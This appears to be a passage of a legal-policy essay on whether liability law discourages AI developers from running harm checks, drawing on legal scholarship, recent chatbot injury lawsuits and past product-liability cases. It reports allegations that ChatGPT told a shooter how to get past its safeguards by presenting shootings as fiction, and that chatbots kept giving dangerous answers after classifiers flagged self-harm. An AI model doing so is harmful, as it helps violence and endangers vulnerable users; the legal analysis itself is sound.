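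De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the doctor liable is better only when getting doctors to verify is critical. They also find that checks by different parties can displace each other. When people get better at supervising an AI system, the developer may invest less in accuracy, and when the system gets more accurate, people may stop supervising it while supervision is still needed. A chatbot developer might likewise spend less on its own harm checks if the businesses using its model ran theirs. But in the two main liability regimes they compare, the liable party pays regardless of what it knew, so checking never creates evidence against whoever does it. Their analysis therefore doesn't capture the problem with flags.

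### Ramakrishnan on why strict liability is only a partial cure

Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, defends negligence as the main source of liability for AI developers but thinks that any liability can discourage them from investigating and disclosing risks. Market pressure already does this to some extent, because studying a product's dangers may damage the company's reputation, and the threat of lawsuits adds to that pressure. A company can use its safety research to prove that it took care, but the research also creates what Ramakrishnan calls "attack surface for plaintiffs' attorneys". Plaintiffs can use it to help prove that the product caused the injury and to show that the company knew of the risk, which makes punitive damages possible.

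Manufacturers of drugs, cars and chemicals have similar incentives, but regulators can require many of them to test their products and report what they find. Ramakrishnan thinks a self-interested AI company has more reason to stay ignorant because it faces no comparable rules. This slightly overstates the difference, since statutes in California and New York, which Ramakrishnan also cites, require the largest developers to adopt safety protocols against catastrophic risks. But those laws would have little to do with a single user asking about painkillers.

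Strict liability makes the company liable whatever it knew, and in the first table it gives the developer exactly the right incentive. Ramakrishnan still thinks that as a cure it would be "a partial one, at most," for two reasons. One is that the company's knowledge would still affect the size of the award, through punitive damages and what juries give for pain and suffering. If the developer in the example were strictly liable and also paid punitive damages averaging more than $3 million per flagged injury, the check would cost it more than the $10 million it would pay without one. Legislatures could abolish such awards, but Ramakrishnan thinks this would be a serious drawback, since compensation alone can be too weak a deterrent.

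The other reason is that a plaintiff still has to prove causation. Ramakrishnan's example is a developer choosing how to release a model that could help criminals carry out cyberattacks. If the developer offers the model only through its own servers, it can log what users do, and a victim may be able to prove that the attacker used that model. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so that anyone can download and run it, misuse becomes more likely, but victims will find it much harder to prove which model the attacker used. The developer may therefore be legally safer if it chooses the more dangerous release. Under negligence, it would risk a jury finding that choice careless, but it wouldn't face that risk under strict liability.

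The same arithmetic applies to harm checks. Suppose the developer is strictly liable, and plaintiffs can always prove causation if there is a flag but only in a share *q* of cases if there isn't. The developer's expected cost is 10*q* without the check and 3 + *q* with it, so the check lowers that cost only if *q* is above a third. For most chatbot injuries, *q* is probably much higher than that, because the conversation shows what the chatbot told the user. For a downloaded model running on a criminal's computer, *q* could be close to zero.

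Ramakrishnan focuses mainly on research into a product's risks, which prevents no injuries until someone acts on it. The argument is therefore strongest for checks that only record what they find, and weaker for a check that prevents seven injuries out of ten. It still matters for building that second kind of check, because a developer has to study how its model fails before it can design a good one. Ramakrishnan finds the problem especially disturbing in AI because so much of the expertise is inside the companies, and society depends on them to discover risks that nobody yet understands well.

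Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could respond by adding damages when a developer injures someone and has not taken reasonable measures to discover and disclose the harm. In the example, that would raise the cost of not checking in the same way as the extra $500,000. Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their models' risks and empower independent parties to make sure they do.

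### Weil's defense of strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil is more optimistic about liability in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), a reply to an earlier article by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung. He argues that AI developers impose risks on other people without paying for them, and that liability corrects this directly by making developers pay. Strict liability is also simpler for courts, because they don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

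Weil also claims that only strict liability encourages companies to look for new safety measures, because negligence law requires no more than established ones. If a developer invents a harm check that no competitor uses, a plaintiff suing for negligence will struggle to show that the developer should have installed it, so *r* will be low and installing the check will mostly create flags. Under strict liability, the developer benefits from every injury the check prevents, whether or not the industry has adopted it. This is a good argument, and it probably outweighs Ramakrishnan's concern about evidence except when causation is hard to prove or punitive damages are very large.

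Weil's proposal for punitive damages would change the second of these exceptions. Courts could award these damages for the catastrophe a system might have caused, without requiring proof of malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks plaintiffs can rarely provide in AI cases. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If the jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk was $2 billion. Split among the 100 plaintiffs, that would give each an extra $20 million.

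Punitive damages of this kind would depend on how dangerous the system was, so a developer that didn't check for danger would owe them too. This would remove much of the extra liability that comes from knowing about a danger. But checking could still give plaintiffs evidence to use against the developer, because the best proof that a system came close to a catastrophe would often be the developer's own test results and flags.

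Weil has since argued that negligence law doesn't cover harmful behavior that nobody could have predicted or prevented, because the developer had no reasonable precaution to take. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the decision to release such a model as negligent, and that jurors would have little sympathy for a company that called its model's dangerous behavior unavoidable. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had tried this defense. In each case the developer said that it had taken reasonable precautions, which is much easier to argue if the developer has a harm check.

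Strict liability may also give a developer no financial reason to check if it has too little money to pay the damages. Suppose the developer in the first table has only $3 million. Under strict liability, it goes bankrupt without the check. With the check, it spends $1 million and then owes $3 million with only $2 million left, so it goes bankrupt anyway. Under negligence, it can avoid bankruptcy by spending $1 million on the check. Ramakrishnan makes this argument about catastrophes that would bankrupt even the largest developers. To address this, Weil proposes requiring insurance that scales with how dangerous a model could be, so that a developer would have to persuade an insurer its system is safe before deploying it.

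### Insurance, regulation, reputation and false alarms

Insurance can also weaken the incentive to check. Bajtelsmit and Thistle model someone who might cause an accident and can learn, at no cost, whether the damages would be large or small. Without that information, they can buy insurance at an average price. If they learn that the damages would be large, they have to pay more for insurance or for care. People who dislike risk may prefer the average price to the chance of paying more, so even free information can make them worse off, under both strict liability and negligence. In practice, insurers can raise a company's premium after a year of high claims, which restores some of the incentive.

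A regulator could encourage checks more directly by fining developers that don't do them. In the first table, a fine of more than $3 million would make checking less expensive than not checking, even under a pure knowledge rule.

The example also leaves out false alarms. A harm check that blocks dangerous answers will also block some harmless ones, which hurts the nurse who can't get a dose more than it hurts the developer. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for online platforms, where strict liability pushes them to remove illegal content but may also lead them to remove legal content to avoid being sued. A developer that pays for every injury but earns only part of the value of its helpful answers has a similar reason to be too cautious.

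Finally, developers lose customers when their products hurt people, and their managers may care about users. De Chiara and colleagues represent both motives with a single number, the cost that a decision-maker feels when someone else gets hurt. In the example, even under a pure knowledge rule, the check is worth buying if each injury costs the developer about $430,000 in lost business, or if its managers would give up that much profit to prevent one. That isn't a large sum for a company with millions of subscribers. *Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort* notes that Facebook and Twitter spent heavily on moderation without any explicit legal standard of effort, presumably in part to avoid public outrage. But outrage depends on what the public finds out, and a published trace in which a chatbot recognized the danger and answered anyway could damage a company more than an injury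 with no such record.

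## How AI lawsuits have treated safety checks

Whether a harm check saves its developer money in the arithmetic above depends largely on how often plaintiffs win without a flag. Nobody can measure that yet, because few AI injury cases have ended in a judgment. By the start of September 2026, plaintiffs had brought more than 30 cases against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms, most of them about ChatGPT (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The complaints show how lawyers use a flag when they have one. A few early rulings show how judges treat a developer accused of having too few safeguards, and how one judge treated a developer that could prove it had worked on them.

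### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account, and the company had banned it. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it didn't know about until after the attack.

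OpenAI has also said it considered alerting the police in 2025 but did not (Associated Press, 2026). The company's threshold for a report is "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

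The parties dispute what happened between the flag and the ban. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators read the conversations, concluded that they "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people", and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Seven families sued in April 2026. On September 2, people who had been at the school filed thirty more complaints, adding the allegation that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that the head of that team took part in the decision, and he denied that public relations played any role. In the statement Bond quotes, he did not say whether the investigators had recommended telling the RCMP.

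A classifier flagged the conversations, but employees then read them, and what employees learn in their jobs ordinarily counts as the company's knowledge. These plaintiffs therefore don't need to explain how a machine's output becomes a company's knowledge. The flag still matters, because without it no employee would have had a reason to look.

The April suits accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting as well as failing to report it. In California, where the families sued, aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the specific wrong and substantial help in committing it. Because the rule requires knowledge, a developer with no harm check would face little risk of liability under it. The claim looks difficult even against OpenAI. The company's knowledge came from the first account, which it closed. Any help ChatGPT gave after June 2025 came through the second account, which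 the company says it hadn't discovered. The plaintiffs will have to connect that help to what OpenAI already knew, perhaps by arguing that it should have recognized a banned user when she came back.

British Columbia filed its own negligence suit in San Francisco on September 21. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, quotes the province's claim that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." The B.C. government (2026) had earlier criticized OpenAI for a "documented failure" to report "explicit, flagged threats", and the flag is what documents that failure. But the province also calls ChatGPT's protections "inadequate and unenforced", a complaint it could have made even if OpenAI had never flagged anyone. Lee (2026), in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, considers the province's legal theory new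 and the obstacles to winning real.

So far, OpenAI has mainly argued in court about where the trials should be held. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company has asked the judge to dismiss dozens of the claims because the shooting raises questions about British Columbia's police, schools, mental-health treatment and gun laws. The choice of country could change how much the flag adds to any damages OpenAI has to pay. Evidence of what a company knew tends to increase awards for pain and suffering and punitive damages, but Canadian courts cap the former and seldom award large amounts of the latter.

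No court has ruled on whether OpenAI is liable. On December 3, U.S. District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the shooter's chat logs, rejecting OpenAI's request to keep them sealed. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she described "a central issue" in the cases as ChatGPT's responses to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. That suggests she does not see the cases as only about a phone call. Mother Jones magazine has reported that the chatbot told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards by presenting shootings as fiction. If the logs confirm this, the plaintiffs will have a claim about a badly designed product that doesn't depend on the flag.

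### Doe v. OpenAI

The plaintiff in *Doe v. OpenAI*, whose lawyers also represent the Tumbler Ridge families, sued in a San Francisco court on April 9, 2026. She mainly alleges that OpenAI restored her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the complaint in the case, adds that the account contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". In November 2025 Doe reported the man to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and promised to act. She says it did nothing. In January 2026 police arrested him on charges of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. These are all allegations, and Doe had no direct access to the man's chat logs, so she relied on the reports he had ChatGPT write about her and on emails he copied her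 on.

One of Doe's claims is negligent entrustment, the rule that makes people liable for lending a car to a friend they can see is drunk. The lender must know, or have reason to know, that the borrower is likely to misuse what is lent. In tort law, "reason to know" usually means already having facts that would lead a reasonable person to that conclusion, and it carries no duty to look for them. If OpenAI had never checked its users' conversations, it would have had no such facts when it restored the account in August 2025. By November it would have had them anyway, because Doe wrote to tell the company. Not checking would therefore have protected OpenAI from this claim for about three months.

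Doe's lawyers also argue that the existence of the classifier's "Mass Casualty Weapons" category, which they say OpenAI never publicly disclosed, "strongly suggests" that such content is a widespread problem on ChatGPT. On this argument, the categories a developer chooses to look for show what it knows about its users in general, even before the classifier has flagged anybody. The inference is weak, because developers have reason to check for serious harms even when they are rare, just as buildings have fire alarms. But a jury might accept it, and a developer that checked for nothing would not face this argument.

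In both Doe's case and the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI reviewed the conversations of someone other than the plaintiffs. American law does not usually require anyone to protect strangers from another person's crimes, so these plaintiffs must first show that OpenAI owed them a duty. A possible model is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. Campus police briefly detained him and let him go, and nobody warned her before he killed her. California's highest court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a potential victim when they determine, or under the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient is dangerous. A therapist could therefore also be liable for carelessly failing to assess a patient. In 1985 the state legislature narrowed the duty to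 cases where the patient had communicated a serious threat against an identifiable victim.

A court may decide that neither version of the rule for therapists applies to an AI developer, but the two would create very different incentives. The 1976 version covers dangers the professional should have recognized. The later one depends on what the patient has said, so a company with no harm check could argue that a threat typed to its chatbot never reached anyone.

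A company can also take on a duty by starting to protect people. Under the rule on negligent undertakings, someone who carelessly performs a protective service can be liable if the effort increased the danger or if people relied on it. This rule penalizes checking, but less than it first appears, because nobody outside OpenAI could have relied on a classifier they had never heard of. Doe has a stronger argument for reliance based on the reply she received in November, since someone who expects the company to act may put off other steps to protect herself.

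### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after his death. Because Adam himself was the user, they can more easily establish that OpenAI owed him a duty of care.

The original complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. His parents allege that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and that no safety mechanism ever ended a conversation or alerted anyone. No court has confirmed these figures. The alleged knowledge comes from a classifier's scores, and the complaint does not describe any employee reading the messages before he died. *Raine* is therefore a clearer test than Tumbler Ridge of whether automated detection can count as a company's knowledge.

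More than half of the flagged messages scored 50% or lower, so OpenAI can argue that most of the flags were closer to suspicions than to findings. But the family's argument depends more on the trend than on any single score. Even if the classifier is often wrong about individual messages, a roughly tenfold rise in a user's weekly count can still be informative. The family also alleges that the system gave the last photograph Adam uploaded, of a noose, a self-harm score of zero.

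Adam's parents use the flags to show what OpenAI could have done, as well as what it knew. They argue that OpenAI already had the technology to detect a crisis and could have used it to end the conversation, as the company did for requests to reproduce copyrighted text. This evidence is valuable in a design-defect claim because the company's own classifier helps to show that a safer product was possible. In October 2025, they amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had also done wrong by weakening its rules on conversations about suicide before Adam died.

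If OpenAI had run no classifier, the family would not have the 377 flags as evidence, but they would still have the transcript, in which they count 213 mentions of suicide by their son. They would have asked why a company with OpenAI's resources had nothing in place to notice those mentions. The flags probably make the case more expensive for OpenAI by supporting punitive damages, but the family would have had a case without them. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the son's death and points to the many times it directed him to seek help.

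### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's case was mainly about missing safeguards. Her son, Sewell Setzer, was 14 when he killed himself in February 2024 after months of romantic and sexual conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional characters. Garcia alleged that the app didn't verify users' ages, gave them no adequate way to report problems, and let minors receive indecent material. Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words.

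In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product insofar as Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app and not the ideas it expressed, reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. She also held that the company owed a duty of care because it had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app.

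Garcia's claims did not require proof that anyone at Character Technologies knew Setzer was in danger. General knowledge of what such chatbots could do was enough, and even that hardly mattered for the design claim. The company could not have ended the case by pointing out that it had no record of a warning about him, because Garcia's complaint was about the lack of safeguards.

Garcia also claimed that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. The app's founders had developed similar technology at Google before leaving to start the company, and Garcia alleged that Google's internal research had found that technology too dangerous to release. Conway accepted that this was enough to allege actual knowledge. Google's earlier safety research therefore helped to keep it in the lawsuit, whereas Character Technologies stayed in because its app lacked safeguards.

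These were rulings on allegations. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or whether better safeguards would have saved Setzer.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Unlike in the other cases, the judge in *Walters v. OpenAI* decided the case on the evidence. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit about gun rights. Its summary included the false claim that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the suit. Riehl soon established that the claim was false and never published it.

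Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the statement as fact, because OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong and ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't open the link he gave it. On negligence, she relied on evidence that OpenAI had done more than others in the industry to reduce such errors. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done differently. He argued that it was careless to release any model capable of making false statements, but she thought this would amount to strict liability.

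Walters v. OpenAI is the best example so far of safety work protecting a developer in court, but it is a modest precedent. A state trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts, and Judge Cason had several independent reasons to rule for OpenAI, including that Walters had suffered no damages. Walters's claim was also unusually weak because the person who read ChatGPT's false statements about him checked whether they were true.

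Another part of the ruling supports the worry that checking for harm gives a developer knowledge that can be used against it in court. Cason treated Walters as a public figure, so he also had to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. She held that knowing ChatGPT sometimes makes mistakes was not enough, because OpenAI was unaware of this particular mistake. If a harm check had scored the sentence as probably false and ChatGPT had sent it anyway, OpenAI's evidence of reasonable care would have been about as strong, but Walters would have had an argument for recklessness. General work on accuracy therefore carried little legal risk for OpenAI, while checking the individual answer could have created some.

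### When the whole industry fails to check

The strongest reason to doubt that developers gain by not checking for harm is that judges do not have to accept an industry's usual practice as reasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper*, tugs without working radios were caught in a storm. The owner could fairly say that going without radios was normal, because only one company on the Atlantic coast supplied its tugs with them.

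Judge Learned Hand replied that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He wrote that courts must decide what is required, because some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". The owner was liable even though the tug masters had no warning, because a reliable receiver cost little and would have given them one they could use.

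Under Hand's ruling, an AI company could be negligent for not looking for suicidal users even if no other company looked for them. This counts against the claim that a developer is safest from liability when it learns nothing. The ruling also counts against part of Weil's argument that negligence law rewards only established safety measures, since Hand required a measure that only one company had adopted.

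A later case is even closer to a harm check. Barbara Helling's eye doctors treated her for years for what they thought was irritation from contact lenses, and did not test her for glaucoma until she was 32. By then she had permanently lost much of her vision. Experts for both sides agreed that eye doctors didn't routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 had the disease. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington State's highest court held the doctors negligent anyway for not discovering her glaucoma sooner, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless.

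Courts rarely do this. Washington's legislature tried to restore the profession's own standard the year after *Helling*, and most judges still treat following industry practice as good evidence of reasonable care, as Cason did in *Walters*. *Helling* also shows that a court can give too little weight to the drawbacks of checking. The judges said little about false positives, which would have outnumbered real cases in a group where the disease is so rare. Harm checks for chatbots have the same problem on a much larger scale. Both cases apply best to checks that are already cheap and accurate, which probably includes a classifier for explicit talk of suicide but not one that predicts which angry teenager will attack a school.

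### Safer alternative designs

Product law reaches a similar result through its test for design defects. In many states, a product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting that design made the product not reasonably safe. A car without a guard around its fuel tank can be defective even if the maker never considered adding one. For a chatbot, the alternative design could be the same model with a harm check that interrupts some conversations.

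California makes it easier for plaintiffs to prove a design defect. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The plaintiff can instead show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A company that never checked for harm would have to persuade a jury that a chatbot with no harm check was the better design, and it would have no testing of its own to support that argument.

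Knowledge matters a little more in a claim for failure to warn of a danger, even under strict liability. In California, a manufacturer is liable for failure to warn only if it knew of the risk or could have known of it from the best scientific knowledge available at the time. Ignorance is again a poor defense because the test includes what other people had discovered, and a developer in 2026 can hardly say that nobody knew chatbots sometimes encourage suicidal users.

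These rules cover a large share of the claims in the cases above. Doe brings two strict product liability claims, and the Raines and Garcia also sued over design. So when users are injured, the law already penalizes developers for not checking, at least in theory.

### Proving that the check would have worked

A plaintiff still has to show that a particular check was feasible and would probably have prevented the injury. For common dangers, feasibility is the easier of the two to show. Since 2022, OpenAI has offered other developers a free tool that scores text for self-harm and violence, so a company selling a chatbot today would struggle to argue that it couldn't detect such content. It could argue that acting on the scores would have blocked too many harmless conversations, but it would need evidence. For rarer dangers, the plaintiff would need an expert to describe a check that works.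 Walters lost his negligence claim because he had nobody who could say what OpenAI should have done.

In *The T.J. Hooper* the evidence on causation was unusually good. The crews of other tugs on the same route had heard the forecasts and taken shelter, so the judges could see what a warning would have changed. An expert in a chatbot case can produce similar evidence by sending the same conversation to a competitor's product many times and counting how often it refuses or offers help. But this test shows only what the chatbot would have said, and the jury also has to decide what the user would have done next. Some users would have gone to a search engine or another chatbot. Courts in older cases often treated suicide as an independent act that broke the chain of causation, with exceptions that plaintiffs now rely on.

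These cases are harder for plaintiffs than they look because the probabilities of the steps multiply. Suppose a check would have flagged 80% of conversations like the plaintiff's, the chatbot would have withheld the dangerous answer in 90% of the flagged conversations, and 60% of users who didn't get the answer would have avoided harm. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance that the check would have prevented the injury is only 43%. The plaintiff therefore loses under the ordinary standard of proof unless the court relaxes it, as Ramakrishnan says courts often do.

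Now suppose the developer did have the check, and it flagged the conversation without stopping the answer. The plaintiff no longer has to prove that a check would have caught the danger, because it did. The chance that acting on the flag would have prevented the injury is 90% of 60%, or 54%, so the plaintiff can win. A flag can therefore decide a case even under a negligence rule that doesn't depend on what the company knew. The percentages are invented, but the effect exists whenever detection is uncertain. This gives developers some reason not to check, and *The T.J. Hooper* doesn't remove that reason.

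Causation is likely to be the hardest issue in the Tumbler Ridge cases. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports that OpenAI argues much of the evidence on causation is in British Columbia, where a California court can't subpoena it. The province says a telephone call "could" have prevented the attack. It will probably have to prove that a call would have prevented it, which depends on what the RCMP would have done with a report about violent conversations eight months before anyone was hurt. A company with no harm check would have an even stronger defense on causation, because the families would have to prove that a classifier would have flagged the account, that reviewers would have considered the danger serious enough to report, and that the police would then have prevented the shooting.

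The cases therefore differ according to who was hurt. When the victim is the user, as in *Raine* and *Garcia*, plaintiffs can sue over the missing safeguard, so a developer gains little by not having one. Plaintiffs depend much more on showing that the company knew about a dangerous person when the victim is a stranger. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Michigan Public (2026) that Tumbler Ridge showed the "moral hazard" of leaving authority over safety to a company like OpenAI. He wants laws that require companies to report threats. However, a law that only required companies to report the threats they find would not require them to look for any.

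### No suit yet rests on a reasoning trace

None of these five sets of cases depends on what a model wrote in its reasoning trace. The conversations in *Walters* and *Garcia* predate OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. Doe and the Raines blame GPT-4o, which answers without first writing out its reasoning. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs rely on a flag, the investigators' recommendation and the conversations. No judge in these cases has yet had to decide whether a sentence like the first chatbot's remark about self-harm shows what its developer knew.

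A plaintiff may not learn that such a sentence exists until after suing. Families usually begin with the conversations on a phone or computer, and OpenAI has generally shown users only summaries of its reasoning models' traces. They would have to request the full traces in discovery. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI argued for keeping the chat logs sealed, citing the Stored Communications Act, which restricts companies from disclosing the contents of their users' messages. According to the Canadian Press, Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT. If other judges agree, developers will have one less reason to refuse a plaintiff's request for the conversation and the trace behind it.

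## What other industries did when research into harm became evidence

AI companies have faced injury lawsuits for only a few years, too short a time to show whether the prospect of discovery changes what they build. Carmakers, chemical companies, hospitals and airlines have dealt with that prospect for decades. Their history offers some evidence on how juries treat a company that studied a danger, and on whether companies respond by studying dangers less.

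### Juries and the carmakers' calculations

The most famous case is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981). In 1972 a new Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind. The fuel tank ruptured, and the fire killed the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burned her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. A jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages on top of about $2.5 million in compensation. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld that amount.

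*The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by the law professor Gary Schwartz, showed that most of the popular account of the case is wrong. In that account, the jury punished Ford for a memo calculating that it was cheaper to let people burn than to spend $11 fixing each Pinto. Ford wrote the memo in 1973 for the federal auto safety regulator, to oppose a proposed standard on fuel leaks in rollovers. It concerned American cars in general, according to the legal blog Overlawyered's summary of Schwartz's findings. Ford estimated that changing 12.5 million vehicles at $11 each would cost about $137 million and bring a benefit of $49.5 million, mostly from preventing 180 deaths, which it valued at the regulator's figure of $200,000 each. The memo did not discuss rear-end collisions, and the trial judge refused to let Grimshaw's lawyers use it to argue for punitive damages.

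The jurors did see damaging evidence. Ford had crash-tested prototypes before selling the Pinto, and the tests showed that the tank could rupture at low speed. An internal report from 1971 recommended delaying better tank protection until 1976 to save $20.9 million. This research counted against Ford mainly because it showed that Ford knew about the defect in this car and sold it anyway. Ford's conduct was closer to that of a chatbot that notes the danger and then tells the user the fatal dose than to that of a company that merely studies risk.

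The myth may still have influenced companies, since managers respond to what they believe juries do. MacCoun repeated the popular version in a law review article, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, nine years after Schwartz corrected it.

Later verdicts gave managers better grounds for concern. In a case described by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, a Honda going less than fifteen miles an hour hit a Dodge minivan. The rear door opened, and six-year-old Sergio Jimenez was thrown out and killed. Chrysler, which made the minivan, had considered a stronger latch that would have cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents per vehicle, but thought the risk was insignificant. A jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages, which an appeals court threw out. In 1999 another jury awarded $4.8 billion against General Motors (GM) over burns in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because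 GM had compared the cost of a safer design with the cost of burn injuries. A judge cut that award to about $1.1 billion.

### Viscusi's mock jurors

These verdicts don't show whether jurors were punishing the analysis or the decision that followed it. To separate the two, Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave almost 500 jury-eligible people a written case about a car accident. In some versions the company had not analyzed the risk. In others it had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the benefits and decided it wasn't worth making. One of these analyses followed the methods government regulators use.

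Doing the analysis made punitive damages larger, even when the analysis was sound. It is less clear whether it also made jurors more likely to award them. The working paper's abstract reports that it did, but the abstract Viscusi published in the *Stanford Law Review* reports only that a sound analysis did not make an award less likely.

The jurors also used the company's own valuation of a life as a starting point for choosing the size of the award. A company that counted each death as a $5 million loss could therefore expect to pay more than one that counted it as $1 million, even though the first had given more weight to safety.

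*Punitive Damages* (Viscusi, 2002) reports two further experiments. Mock jurors again punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but the size of the awards depended on how the company presented its analysis. The jurors also could not, or would not, follow instructions designed to produce efficient awards. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that state judges made fewer errors than jurors, which matters because judges can reduce an award, as they did in *Grimshaw* and the GM case.

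All of these results come from one researcher, and other scholars have questioned related work. Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* criticized an earlier study by Viscusi and the psychologist Reid Hastie, which concluded that hindsight makes juries bad at setting punitive damages. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* reviewed a book of some twenty jury experiments, including Viscusi's, and discussed their limits as a guide to real trials. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to rely on the book and similar studies in *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), because Exxon had partly paid for the research.

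The experiment is also biased in favor of the company that didn't research the danger. In a real trial, the plaintiff's lawyers would spend days attacking that company for selling a car without studying it, and a short written case can't reproduce that.

For harm checks, the finding applies when a check flags a danger and the answer goes out anyway. Jurors might compare one sentence about self-harm with one dead teenager, much as Viscusi thinks they compare a 50-cent part with one dead child. In the earlier arithmetic, that would raise punitive damages for the two flagged injuries but add nothing for the seven the check prevented, because nobody sues over those. A cost-benefit analysis that ends in a decision to do nothing prevents no injuries, so a carmaker loses less by skipping it than an AI developer loses by skipping a harm check.

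### Did carmakers stop looking?

Viscusi's *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015) argues that GM, for example, failed to think systematically about safety because courts had been hostile to companies' risk analyses. For more than a decade, GM did not recall cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position and disable the airbags. The compensation fund it set up linked the switch to 124 deaths. *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions* is more cautious, saying that GM's lack of systematic thinking "may be attributable" to the earlier verdicts.

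The more careful version is better, since the failure had other causes. For instance, GM's engineers did not understand for years that the switch affected the airbags. But an investigation that GM commissioned in 2014 found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. A GM training presentation from 2008 had told staff to avoid words such as "defect" and "deathtrap". This is good evidence that fear of litigation changed what people wrote down, but weaker evidence that they investigated less, although engineers who don't write down what they learn will have trouble learning from one another. An AI developer could similarly keep its harm check but store fewer of the results.

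### Wagner on untested chemicals

The best-known argument that companies avoid research altogether is about chemicals. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, reports that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce, and partly blames injury law. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure has to prove that a particular chemical can cause it. The manufacturer is in the best position to do the research, but the results could supply that proof. If it does no research, it will usually escape liability, because victims and governments are unlikely to do it themselves.

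Wagner distinguishes this kind of ignorance from questions that science can't answer. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would need about three million exposed animals and three million more for comparison. Nobody can blame a company for not running a study that large, but most of the missing tests were much more ordinary, and Wagner calls the resulting uncertainty preventable.

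Liability could explain the lack of testing, but so could the expense of testing and a lack of demand for it. Wagner also blames markets and regulators, and observes that nobody seemed to have studied how liability rules affect testing for long-term harm. A later voluntary program suggests that demand mattered a good deal. In 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency, an environmental group and the chemical industry's trade association asked manufacturers to volunteer basic safety data on the most widely used chemicals. Companies agreed to provide it for more than 2,000 of them, without any change in injury law. However, some of the data already existed, and basic screening is less likely to prove a plaintiff's case than a long-term cancer study.

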